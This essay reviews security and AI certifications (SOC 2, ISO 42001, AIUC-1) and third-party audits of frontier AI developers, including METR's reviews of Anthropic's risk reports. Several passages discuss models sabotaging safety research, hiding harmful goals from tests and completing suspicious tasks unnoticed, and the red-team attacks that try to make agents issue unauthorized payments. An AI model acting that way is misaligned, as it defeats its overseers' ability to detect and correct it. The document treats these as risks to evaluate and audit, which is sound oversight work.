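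The payroll firm could use its access reviews or merely perform them for the auditor. If it uses them, managers remove accounts throughout the year, the security lead can delay a release, and someone fixes the procedure when a review misses an account. If it performs them for the auditor, it completes all four quarterly reviews in the week before the audit and removes no accounts. A customer can ask when the reviews took place, how many accounts they removed, and what the firm changed as a result. A firm that uses its reviews should be able to answer quickly.

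A firm's motive for getting certified also matters. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues argue that many firms adopt these standards to look legitimate, and so have less reason to change how they work. Madsen and colleagues reply that if this were the usual motive, certified workplaces wouldn't be so much stronger on practical prevention. Their reply is convincing for Danish workplaces, but SOC 2 is more worrying because many companies buy a report only after a customer demands one.

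### Data breaches

The obvious study of ISO 27001 and SOC 2 would match certified companies with uncertified ones and compare their breaches. This is much harder to do well than a study of injuries. SOC 2 reports are confidential, so researchers can't easily tell which companies have one or what it covers. Companies often don't disclose breaches unless a law requires it, and some never discover them.

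Certification may also change the share of breaches that a company detects. Suppose it cuts the number of breaches across a group of companies from 10 to 5, but better monitoring raises the share they detect from 40% to 80%. The group would report 4 breaches both before and after certification, so a study that relied on reported breaches would find no benefit.

A study also has to establish whether each breached system was inside the audit boundary, and outsiders may be unable to do this, as the PowerSchool case showed.

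Most of the available figures come from organizations with an interest in certification. HITRUST's 2025 *Trust Report* says that 99.41% of the environments it certified had no reported breach in 2024. But the report doesn't compare them with a matched group of uncertified environments, and companies that pay for a demanding certification probably had better security to begin with. HITRUST also certifies against more detailed controls than SOC 2 does, so the figure wouldn't apply to SOC 2 even if certification had caused the low breach rate.

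The British government reports that organizations with Cyber Essentials, its basic security certification, make 92% fewer insurance claims. The scheme requires a short, fixed list of technical controls, such as prompt software updates. There are good reasons to expect these controls to help, but 92% is too large to attribute entirely to certification. Small British companies that certify their whole organization can get insurance with the certificate, so the certified group may include many policyholders who would rarely have claimed anyway.

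Research on hospitals gives some independent evidence about symbolic adoption, though not about certification. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017), Angst, Block and colleagues studied more than 5,000 US hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013. Buying more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. The technology worked less well at hospitals they classed as symbolic adopters, which were more likely to be breached. They inferred which hospitals were symbolic adopters from traits such as size and age, without observing how staff used the technology, so they probably misclassified some.

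This evidence is equally weak support for claims that a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate lowers the chance of a breach and for claims that it doesn't. A buyer can reasonably treat either document as a reason to look more closely at a supplier, but shouldn't lower its estimate of breach risk by any particular percentage.

Insurers could improve the evidence because they know which clients had breaches and could collect audit reports when they sell a policy. A good study would follow the same companies for several years before and after their first audit, count only breaches of systems inside the audit boundary, and record how strict the main controls were. It could then test whether companies that review access quarterly have fewer breaches than those that review it annually, which would be more useful to a standard setter than an average across all certified companies.

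### Rare and severe harm

Studies of injuries work because injuries are common. A company with 200 workers and a rate of 3 injuries per 100 workers expects 6 a year, so a researcher can measure a change with a modest number of companies. As harm becomes rarer, the number required rises quickly. This table shows roughly how many organizations a one-year study would need in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction, using the conventional 5% test of statistical significance:

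| Harm | Usual frequency | Organizations needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary injuries | 6 a year per organization | About 60 |
| Data breaches | 1 in 50 organizations a year | About 17,000 |
| Disasters | 1 in 1,000 organizations a year | About 350,000 |

The frequencies are invented, and a real study of injuries would need more companies because companies vary. Even so, the order of magnitude shows why this kind of research can't be expected to give a clear answer about disasters.

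In the Spanish study, Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues found that certified firms had slightly fewer minor accidents than uncertified firms (54 per 1,000 employees against 62) but more deaths (0.586 per 1,000 against 0.046). The death rate was almost 13 times as high at certified firms, but this comparison alone doesn't show that certification made work more deadly.

The deaths are a reason to distrust the comparison, but they don't show that certificates are dangerous. The study averaged the fatal accident rates of individual firms, so one death at a two-person firm would produce nearly half of the certified group's figure. In the study's models, certification, industry and company size together explained only 0.2% of the variation in fatal accidents. More than a third of the firms reportedly had a certificate, which also seems high for a sample that included many very small businesses.

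Preventing small accidents also prevents large ones when both have the same cause. If workers slip on spilled oil, cleaning it up will prevent both bruises and fatal falls. But a refinery can reduce slips while neglecting the valves and alarms that prevent an explosion. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported in 2007 that BP had mistaken falling personal injury rates for a sign that its refineries were safe from accidents like the explosion.

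Responsible Care is another reason not to infer a program's effect on one kind of harm from its effect on another. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated that the program reduced accidents at chemical plants. King and Lenox's emissions figures don't show this benefit. Members may have had more reason to take the accident rules seriously, because an accident can destroy a company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbors.

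Some evidence also suggests that management systems help most where failures can spread. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 certified US manufacturers and found larger gains in more complex and tightly coupled operations, where one failure quickly sets off others. This is encouraging because disasters often begin that way. But according to Madsen and colleagues, the study measured safety by violations of safety rules, not by disasters such as explosions.

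A more promising approach is to measure the events that would have to come before a disaster. The payroll firm may never suffer a theft of all its customers' bank details, but it can record how often a single engineer could have released code without approval, or how long a former contractor's account stayed open. A fall in these numbers is good evidence only if the events they measure could plausibly lead to the theft, and a clever attacker might still use a path that nobody measures.

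Even this evidence would be sparse for frontier AI developers, because there are too few of them for a statistical comparison of disasters between certified and uncertified developers. An auditor could still record how often a developer missed a required test, released a model before its safeguards were ready or found a dangerous capability late. Those counts would help show whether the developer takes its safety framework seriously, but not how likely a catastrophe is even if it does.

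## Certificates that AI companies can already obtain

The certificates and audit reports that AI companies can already obtain mostly cover how they manage AI and protect customers' data. Since 2025, companies have also been able to get an AI agent certified, meaning a system in which a model takes actions, such as changing records or sending money, as well as answering questions. No common certificate yet shows how often a frontier developer misses a safety test or releases a model before its safeguards are ready.

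### What ISO 42001 requires

ISO 42001 has the same structure as ISO 27001. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, and each leaves the client something to decide:

| Clause | What the client must do | What the client decides |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Identify its roles in AI and who has an interest in them | Which activities the certificate covers |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | What the policy promises |
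| 6. Planning | Assess risks and impacts, choose controls and set objectives | How much risk is acceptable |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and documents | What competence each job needs |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the assessments and controls | How often to repeat the assessments |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, audit itself and hold management reviews | What to measure |
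| 10. Improvement | Correct nonconformities | How to correct them |

Annex A lists 38 controls in nine groups, which cover AI policies, internal organization, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, data, information for outsiders, responsible use, and relations with suppliers and customers. As in ISO 27001, the client can omit controls if it justifies the omission.

One ISO 42001 control requires the client to define how it will test an AI system and what criteria it will use. Suppose the payroll firm's AI model answers 10,000 questions about pay each month. If the firm tolerates a 2% error rate, the model could give employees about 200 wrong answers a month, compared with about 20 at 0.2%. The standard doesn't set the limit, so the firm could get the certificate with either rate.

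The impact assessment is the main addition to ISO 27001's requirements. A security risk assessment mostly covers harm to the company and its information, but here the client must consider what the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to individuals, groups and society. It records the results and takes them into account in its risk assessment. The payroll firm might realize that an employee who gets a wrong answer about sick pay could come to work ill, a harm that a list of security threats would not include.

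The client chooses the method, though, and decides whether to show outsiders the results. The standard also doesn't set a level of impact at which the client must withdraw the system. An auditor can object if the payroll firm never considered sick employees, but will find it harder to object if the firm considered them and called the harm minor.

A company that already has an ISO 27001 certificate can't simply extend it to AI. BSI, a British certification body, says that ISO 42001 needs its own scope statement and that a company's responsibilities depend on whether it produces, provides or uses AI. The payroll firm could certify only its use of AI and leave out the model it offers to customers' employees.

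### Rules for the certifiers

A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, applies to the bodies that issue ISO 42001 certificates. According to Tesseract Academy, accreditation bodies assess certifiers against ISO 42006 and never against ISO 42001, though people often confuse the two. The summary in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* lists rules on defining the scope, choosing the audit team, calculating audit time, using outside experts, and suspending or withdrawing certificates.

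Such rules matter because an auditor skilled at checking policies and meeting minutes may not know whether a test of an AI model makes sense. If the payroll firm tested its model only on questions written by its own engineers, an auditor with experience in AI would probably ask how the model handles the vaguer questions that employees type.

ISO published ISO 42006, its rules for bodies that certify against ISO 42001, in July 2025, 19 months after ISO 42001 itself. Certifiers issued the first ISO 42001 certificates in 2024, according to The Compliance Atlas' *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2026), which describes the profession as still working out what evidence to ask for. Early certificates aren't necessarily worse, since accreditation bodies could already check certifiers against the general rules for certification. But a customer comparing an early certificate with a recent one should ask whether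 the certifier has moved to the new rules.

### A certificate for one agent

The startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. It has more than 50 controls in six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* notes that some requirements are mandatory and others optional.

AIUC described its certification process in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a July 2026 response to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. Outside auditors accredited by AIUC assess the controls. AIUC runs the technical tests itself, reviews all the material and issues the certificate. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, which contributed to the standard, testers carry out attacks every quarter, and operational,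 legal and technical controls are reviewed every year.

Suppose the payroll firm turns its model into an agent that can correct underpayments. This case is similar to AIUC's example of an agent that might issue unauthorized refunds. The firm would have to show that the agent can use only approved tools and has a transaction limit, and that the software records each action. It could add human approval for sensitive payments as a supplementary control. A tester would then try to make the agent issue unauthorized payments. An ISO 42001 auditor might confirm only that the firm had planned and carried out such a test.

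This is an improvement on reading policies, but the number of tests can make the results seem more certain than they are. KPMG (2026) announced that its product aIQ Capture had undergone more than 900 technical tests as part of AIUC-1 certification. If an agent passed all of 900 tests drawn at random from the attacks it will face, a buyer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.33% of attacks succeed. An attacker who tried 1,000 times might still succeed about three times. If the 900 tests were spread evenly over nine kinds of failure, each kind would get only 100 tests, and the limit for any one kind would be about 3%. Real attackers also repeat whatever works instead of choosing attacks at random.

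The other weakness is that the agent can change between tests. If the payroll firm updates its agent every week, a quarterly test examines only one of every 13 versions. AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board that a change to the model, its instructions, tools or permissions should prompt a new assessment of whatever the change affects. A buyer should write that requirement into the contract, because a new tool could let a previously harmless agent move money.

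### The AICPA's partnership with AIUC

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) says it combines SOC 2 and AIUC-1. The certification is in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

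The combination makes sense because neither kind of test replaces the other. A SOC 2 auditor can test who has access to the payroll firm's agent and who approves changes to it, while AIUC can test whether the agent leaks a colleague's salary. The draft SOC 2 criteria mention AI only in points of focus, so AIUC-1 would add firmer requirements than the AICPA proposes for SOC 2.

Readers of the first reports should check how much of the work the accountant did, and whether the accountant's opinion covers the agent's behavior or only the controls around it. An accountant whose opinion depends on AIUC's tests needs grounds to trust them, such as the test records and the results of repeating a few attacks. "Business risk" is also narrower than it may sound, because an agent could cause serious harm to strangers at little cost to its owner.

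### How much each standard leaves to the client

| | ISO 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the requirements | ISO | AIUC, with outside contributors |
| Subject | How an organization manages AI | One agent, its controls and its behavior |
| Schedule | Yearly audits in a three-year cycle | Yearly audit and quarterly tests |
| Supervisor of the auditors | An accreditation body, if the certifier is accredited | AIUC |
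| Left to the client | Scope, acceptable risk, controls, test criteria, certifier | Which agent, tools and data flows to include, optional controls, auditor |

The payroll firm would have less freedom under AIUC-1, mainly because AIUC designs the attacks, whereas a firm that writes its own test can leave out the questions its model gets wrong. Mindgard reports that AIUC draws on more than 5,000 attack scenarios and updates them every quarter, so a company can't prepare for a fixed list.

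The vendor still has a lot of control over what the audit covers. Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which one to certify. The payroll firm might certify the agent that answers questions but not the one that moves money, then display the badge on a page advertising both. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. He also warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society domains, where the results depend most on judgment.

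### Who gains when an agent passes

Supporters say AIUC-1 provides the technical testing that ISO 42001 lacks. Danny Manimbo of Schellman, the first AIUC-1 auditor, says it "fills a critical gap" and calls the two standards complementary. The accounting firm Sensiba, a provisionally accredited AIUC-1 auditor, adds that a company with ISO 42001 can reuse some of its controls for AIUC-1. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the AIUC-1 consortium, praises the standard's testable requirements. These supporters all have a stake in AIUC-1, but they are right about the testing.

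The podcast episode *AIUC-1*, with guests from AIUC and Schellman, makes the bolder claim that nobody can turn this audit into a cheap commodity, because an agent either passes thousands of attacks or doesn't. That would be a strong answer to the problems in SOC 2, where auditors compete on speed and price. But somebody has to decide how many successful attacks an agent may allow and still pass, and commercial pressure can loosen that limit just as it can sway an accountant's judgment. The client also chooses the auditor for policies and other controls, so auditors can still compete on speed and price for that part of the audit.

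The most serious criticism of AIUC is Zack Korman's argument, cited by Zeltser, that its combination of roles creates a conflict of interest at every step. As Zeltser describes it, AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He compares AIUC to credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Unlike AIUC, ISO certification divides these roles among separate organizations.

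AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money if a certified agent causes losses. The strength of this incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC pays. Suppose, for illustration, that AIUC makes $10,000 from a certificate, and that passing a weak agent raises the chance of a $1 million insurance claim by 2 percentage points. The extra claims cost $20,000 on average, so AIUC loses money by passing the agent if it pays the claims in full. If other insurers pay nine-tenths, AIUC's share is only $2,000 and it profits from passing the agent. Other insurers may pay part of AIUC's losses in practice, because according to the podcast episode the insurance comes through Lloyd's of London, a market in which many insurers share risks.

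Insurers also have no financial reason to worry about harm beyond the policy's limit. If a policy pays at most $50 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether an agent causes $50 million of damage or $5 billion. The founders' argument is therefore fairly good for everyday failures, such as a wrong refund, but weak for disasters.

An insurer can use certificates without writing the standard. Armilla's *From ISO/IEC 42001 Certification to Insurable AI* describes a company that considers both ISO 42001 evidence and its own technical evaluation when it insures AI. This separates the author of the standard from the party that profits when more companies pass. AIUC could get much of the same benefit by paying an outside laboratory to repeat a random sample of its tests and by publishing how many agents fail. AIUC already acknowledges its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few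 assurance providers can lead to "correlated false confidence".

### What frontier developers hold

Several frontier developers already have some of these documents. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified its AI management system under ISO 42001, and it also has an ISO 27001 certificate and SOC 2 reports. OpenAI has a SOC 2 type 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate that cover its business products and API. Google's cloud division has both ISO certificates and SOC 2 reports.

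Amazon's cloud division received an ISO 42001 certificate in November 2024 for four named services. One of them, Bedrock, gives customers access to models from several developers. Another reads documents, and a third transcribes speech. The list is useful to someone buying one of these services, but it doesn't establish whether the auditors examined how Amazon trains its most capable models. Companies often add services at a later audit, so an older certificate may not list everything now covered.

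People worried about severe risks from frontier AI need to know about three other subjects: whether a model has dangerous capabilities, whether someone could steal its weights (the numbers that result from training and that anyone needs to run the model), and how the developer uses its models internally. The four documents touch on these only in part:

| Document | Dangerous capabilities | Theft of weights | Internal use of models |
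|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | Normally outside | Covered where the weights are in the examined system | Normally outside, unless it affects the service |
| ISO 27001 certificate | Normally outside | Covered if the scope includes every system that holds them | Covered only as a security matter |
| ISO 42001 certificate | Covered as far as the client's own assessments go | Mostly left to security standards | Covered if the scope includes it |
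| AIUC-1 certificate | Covered in part, for the certified agent | Not the main subject | Covered only if the client certifies an internal agent |

Of these certificates, ISO 42001 comes closest to covering dangerous capabilities. Its impact assessment should consider foreseeable misuse, so a developer whose chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon would have a poor assessment if it never considered that risk. But the developer still decides how to test for the capability and what result is acceptable.

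SOC 2 and ISO 27001 are more relevant to the theft of weights, since many of the controls that protect customers' data also protect the servers that run the model. The audit's boundary matters even more here than it did for the payroll firm, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights. A developer might keep one copy on the servers its customers use and another on a research cluster outside the audit. Even if both copies are inside the boundary, a SOC 2 auditor judges the controls against commitments to customers, who may have asked only for protection from ordinary criminals. Stopping a foreign intelligence agency is much harder, and the developer may never have promised anyone that it would.

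Internal use is the easiest of the three to miss, because a model with no customers has no service for a SOC 2 auditor to examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that audits of frontier developers should cover internal deployment, information security and the way companies make safety decisions, because a model can cause harm without being released. Two of the paper's contributors work at AIUC, whose AIUC-1 certificate covers one agent at a time. A developer could hold a valid certificate for its coding agent while its engineers use a far more capable model that no outside auditor has examined.

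The scope line on an ISO 42001 certificate can show whether the certificate covers a developer's internal use of its models. To take two invented examples, "Development, provision and internal use of general-purpose AI models" would cover it, while "Provision of an AI assistant to business customers" would not. The same developer could have either line on its certificate. If the line is unclear, a customer or regulator can ask the developer whether the auditors examined any model before its release, and which one.

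## Auditing a frontier AI developer against its own safety framework

A developer can hold every certificate in the previous section even if no outsider has checked whether it keeps the promises in its safety framework. A compliance review would check this. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how to conduct one. Twelve companies had published a framework by May 2025, and two of them, Anthropic and G42, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

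### Choosing the reviewer and the evidence

No single kind of firm has all the skills a review needs. The four largest accounting firms know how to run a compliance review and protect confidential documents, but they know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR know the models well but had no experience of compliance reviews when Homewood and colleagues wrote. A developer could therefore hire an accounting firm, with an evaluation firm as its subcontractor. One of them should be responsible for the whole result, because otherwise each may assume that the other checked something, as the payroll firm and its support contractor did with log-ins.

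The reviewer's access determines what it can find. Organization charts and board minutes show how the developer intends to govern itself. Internal reports and process documents describe its procedures, while interviews and walkthroughs show what staff do in practice. The reviewer can check technical claims against test results, system logs and the model itself. More access makes the findings more reliable but also raises the risk that confidential information will leak. The developer can reduce that risk by letting reviewers read sensitive documents only in a supervised room and recording which files they open.

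Employees may also keep quiet because they fear retaliation, have signed confidentiality agreements or receive rewards that depend on the company's success, according to Homewood and colleagues. For example, an engineer who owns shares may not want to delay the next release. Private interviews and anonymous surveys help. The reviewer should also choose whom to interview, because the developer might otherwise offer only people who have memorized the procedure.

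### Three ways to measure compliance

Suppose a developer's framework contains the promise "We test each model for dangerous capabilities before release." Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to assess such a promise:

| Method | What the reviewer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use the framework as written | Grades the promise as met, partly met or not met | Reviewers may disagree about what counts as a test |
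| Turn it into controls | Checks specific rules, such as a deadline for finishing the tests | Writing the controls costs money, and rigid ones may not fit new risks |
| Turn it into processes | Scores how mature the testing process is, often from 1 to 5 | A mature process can still skip one model |

Auditing against the framework as written takes little effort, and outsiders can easily match each grade to a promise. This works when the promise is precise, but the one above is so vague that a developer could claim to have kept it by asking a model three questions.

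Maturity scores suit work that a developer improves over time. Homewood and colleagues give the example of forecasting when models will reach dangerous capability levels. A developer that does little or no forecasting gets a 1. To get a 3, which is often the target, it must forecast consistently and use the forecasts in its decisions. To get a 5, its forecasts must be as accurate as those of the best human forecasters. Homewood and colleagues consider this method more elaborate than a compliance review needs, because the developer has to define several levels when only one counts as compliance.

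Controls are the best choice for a promise about releases. They specify what staff should do and what the reviewer should look for, and both SOC 2 auditors and the developers they audit already know the method.

### One promise, four controls

The invented developer releases six models a year. It could turn its promise into these controls:

| Subject | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The safety team finishes its biology and cyberattack tests at least seven days before release. | Test logs with dates, compared with the log of the software that releases models |
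| Version | The team tests the same version that the developer releases. | A digital fingerprint of the tested weights, compared with that of the released weights |
| Effort | The team tests a copy that hasn't learned to refuse requests, and outside experts spend at least 100 hours trying to draw out dangerous abilities. | Test settings, the experts' time records and a few tests that the reviewer repeats |
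| Decision | A safety officer outside the product team compares the results with the framework's threshold, and software blocks the release until the officer signs. | The signed comparisons, and an attempt to release an unsigned model in a test copy |

Sampling suited the payroll firm's 2,000 software changes, but it makes no sense for the developer's six releases. If the developer skipped the tests for one model, a random sample of three releases would miss it half the time. The reviewer should check all four controls for every release, which takes only 24 checks.

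The reviewer also has to make sure that there were only six. Customer usage records might show a seventh model that the developer gave to one large customer as a preview. The framework determines whether that preview counts as a "release", and whether a powerful model used only by the developer's own engineers counts as one. If the wording is unclear, the reviewer should report this rather than adopt the reading that lets the developer pass.

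Suppose a developer passes 23 of 24 checks. It fails the other because it finished testing its fourth model on May 4, trained it for another five days and released it on May 20. The release met the deadline, but nobody had tested that version. A failure rate of about 4% might be tolerable for routine software changes, but it means little here because the untested version could be the only dangerous one. The reviewer should ask what the extra training changed, and the developer should repeat the tests on the released version.

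Some promises can't be turned into controls. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 framework, which says the company "may also solicit external expert input" before some decisions. Because of the word "may", the company keeps this promise whether or not it consults anyone. Homewood and colleagues recommend stating what would trigger the consultation. Until the developer does that, the reviewer should mark the promise as untestable so that readers don't count it as a pass.

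The developer, or a firm it hires, writes the controls before the review, so the developer has the same incentive as the payroll firm to write loose ones. For example, a promise of "at least 100 hours" could become a control that requires "appropriate effort". The reviewer can expose this by printing each promise next to its controls and noting what the controls leave out.

The developer should also decide before the review what it will delay if the result is bad. It could, for example, commit to releasing nothing new until the version control works. That decision is harder to make afterwards, when a model is ready for release and a competitor is about to release one. Homewood and colleagues warn that such commitments can also encourage hasty fixes, so the reviewer should test the fix before the developer resumes releases.

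One of the proposed middle options for publication is to announce the overall result publicly and give a summary to customers and government bodies. In this example, the public would learn that the developer mostly complied, but not that it had released an untested model. A published summary should at least name each failed control and the model it affected.

### A perfect score with a dangerous threshold

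The following year, all 24 checks pass. In one of the developer's tests, volunteers with no training in biology attempt a laboratory exercise that stands in for a step in making a biological weapon. Without AI, 5% succeed. The framework requires stronger safeguards once 50% succeed with a model's help. With the newest model, 40% succeed, so the safety officer signs and the developer releases the model with ordinary safeguards.

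The compliance review finds nothing wrong, although the model makes an untrained person eight times as likely to succeed. A reviewer assessing adequacy would ask whether 50% is a reasonable threshold, whether the exercise resembles the real task, and whether the framework leaves out other serious risks. The reviewer might conclude that the developer should have strengthened its safeguards at 10%.

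Adequacy reviews are harder to do consistently because two biologists may disagree about the exercise, while any two competent reviewers should agree on whether the officer signed before the release. Even if the biologists agree on how much the model raises the risk, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable to people who never chose to bear it. A reviewer can inform that decision but can't settle it by testing.

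For these reasons, developers and auditors may prefer compliance reviews. These reviews are useful because a good framework does little if nobody follows it. But a clean result could lead people to trust a bad framework. A compliance report should therefore list the thresholds and state near the top whether the reviewer judged them.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which tell readers how much an auditor could have discovered:

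| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can catch | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually weeks, with the ability to query the model and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice, and any concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal documents, staff interviews and deeper technical access | Negligence and cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and undisclosed models |
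| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access and the authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks built into hardware | Deliberate deception, even through fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An AAL-1 auditor of the hypothetical developer would probably accept the list of six releases without checking it. An AAL-2 auditor would check whether the tested models were the released ones, and so would catch the mistake with the fourth. An AAL-3 auditor would also use records of computing power to look for models that the developer never mentioned.

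The levels describe the auditor's confidence, not the developer's safety. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are terrible.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. Those sums are small for a leading developer, and technology and staff are bigger obstacles. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

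### Outside standards and findings that lapse

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to compare a developer's practices with applicable regulations and the industry's best practices, as well as with the developer's own framework. An auditor who knew that other developers strengthen their safeguards at 10% could then object to a 50% threshold, even if the developer had fully followed its framework.

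Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has written sufficiently detailed standards that the whole field accepts. Industry practice is also a weak yardstick if every developer sets its threshold too high. Until better standards exist, an auditor can at least publish a comparison of developers' thresholds and ask developers to justify any that are unusually lax. PCI DSS similarly lets a company depart from its defaults if it explains why.

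They also propose that each finding name the model version, safety settings and release method it applies to. If any of these changed materially, the finding would lapse automatically until an auditor had looked again. For example, an auditor might find that a model can't carry out a cyberattack unaided. If the developer then lets the model run programs on the internet, nobody should rely on the old finding.

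A SOC 2 report doesn't lapse automatically when the audited system changes materially. But automatic lapses need a definition of a material change, and there is no consensus on one yet. If every small update counted, findings would lapse constantly and readers would learn to ignore the warnings. The auditor and developer could agree in advance on a list of triggers, such as new tools, further training or a weaker filter. The auditor could then check the change log to see whether the developer had reported these changes.

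### What METR's reviews have found

METR has published the most informative reviews so far. They mostly examine a developer's argument that its models pose little risk, and don't check each promise in its framework. This makes them closer to adequacy reviews, though they judge the risk from particular models more than the framework itself.

Anthropic published the first such argument in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presents the argument as practice for obligations that the company's framework might later impose. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for instance by hiding flaws in safety research. METR reviewed that report and later a second one, on Claude Opus 4.6.

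METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". But METR found significant problems in the reasoning behind 8 of the 15 claims it rated. It was least willing to accept the claim that Opus 4.6 would very probably be unable to hide harmful goals from Anthropic's tests. It also objected that Anthropic's main evidence on the limits of the model's abilities was a small survey of its own employees.

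Access to private information improved METR's review. METR read the full report, including five passages the public couldn't see, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. Some answers resolved METR's objections, while others revealed new problems, such as flaws in an experiment on whether the model could complete suspicious tasks unnoticed. The flaws probably made the model look more capable than it was, but finding them made METR slightly more worried that other experiments contained undiscovered mistakes.

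In May, METR (2026) was harsher about another Anthropic report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". A reader who saw only that METR agreed would miss these problems, just as someone who reads only the clean opinion in a SOC 2 report misses the exceptions.

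### How much the developer controls the review

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it access and free use of their models. It therefore risks no fee by being strict, but it could lose access. Developers also have a say in what METR publishes, and the terms vary a lot.

For a September 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) could query the model for ten business days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic reviewed and edited the summary before METR approved the final text. This arrangement resembles AAL-1. The following month, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's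 report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

Evaluators have since gained deeper access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's, and that the company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Whether they sell it other services also matters, because Homewood and colleagues identify such sales as a source of overly favorable reviews.

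METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, gave the first results from this deeper access. It studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

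The redactions may be justified, since publishing a method for faster AI research could be dangerous. But readers have to trust METR's judgment, whereas readers of a SOC 2 report can look at the individual tests. A second reviewer could read the hidden evidence and publish only whether they agree with METR's conclusion. That would add some assurance without revealing more to competitors.

Compliance and risk can diverge in practice. A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Reviewers can thus agree about the level of risk and still be unsure whether the models crossed the threshold. When that happens, the threshold needs a clearer definition or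 better measurement.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal model and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, without waiting for public releases, so it can examine unreleased models. Here too, the companies approved which private information METR could publish.

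OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, 2026. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. The legal scholar Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's arrangement will create meaningful oversight. That doubt is reasonable as long as the developer chooses its evaluators and can redact what they write. Still, these reviewers have published criticisms of the company that gave them access, which SOC 2 auditors seldom do.

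### Frameworks that change between audits

A developer may change its safety commitments between annual audits. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026, and dropped an earlier commitment to pause development unilaterally under some conditions. By July 8, Anthropic had reached version 3.4. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

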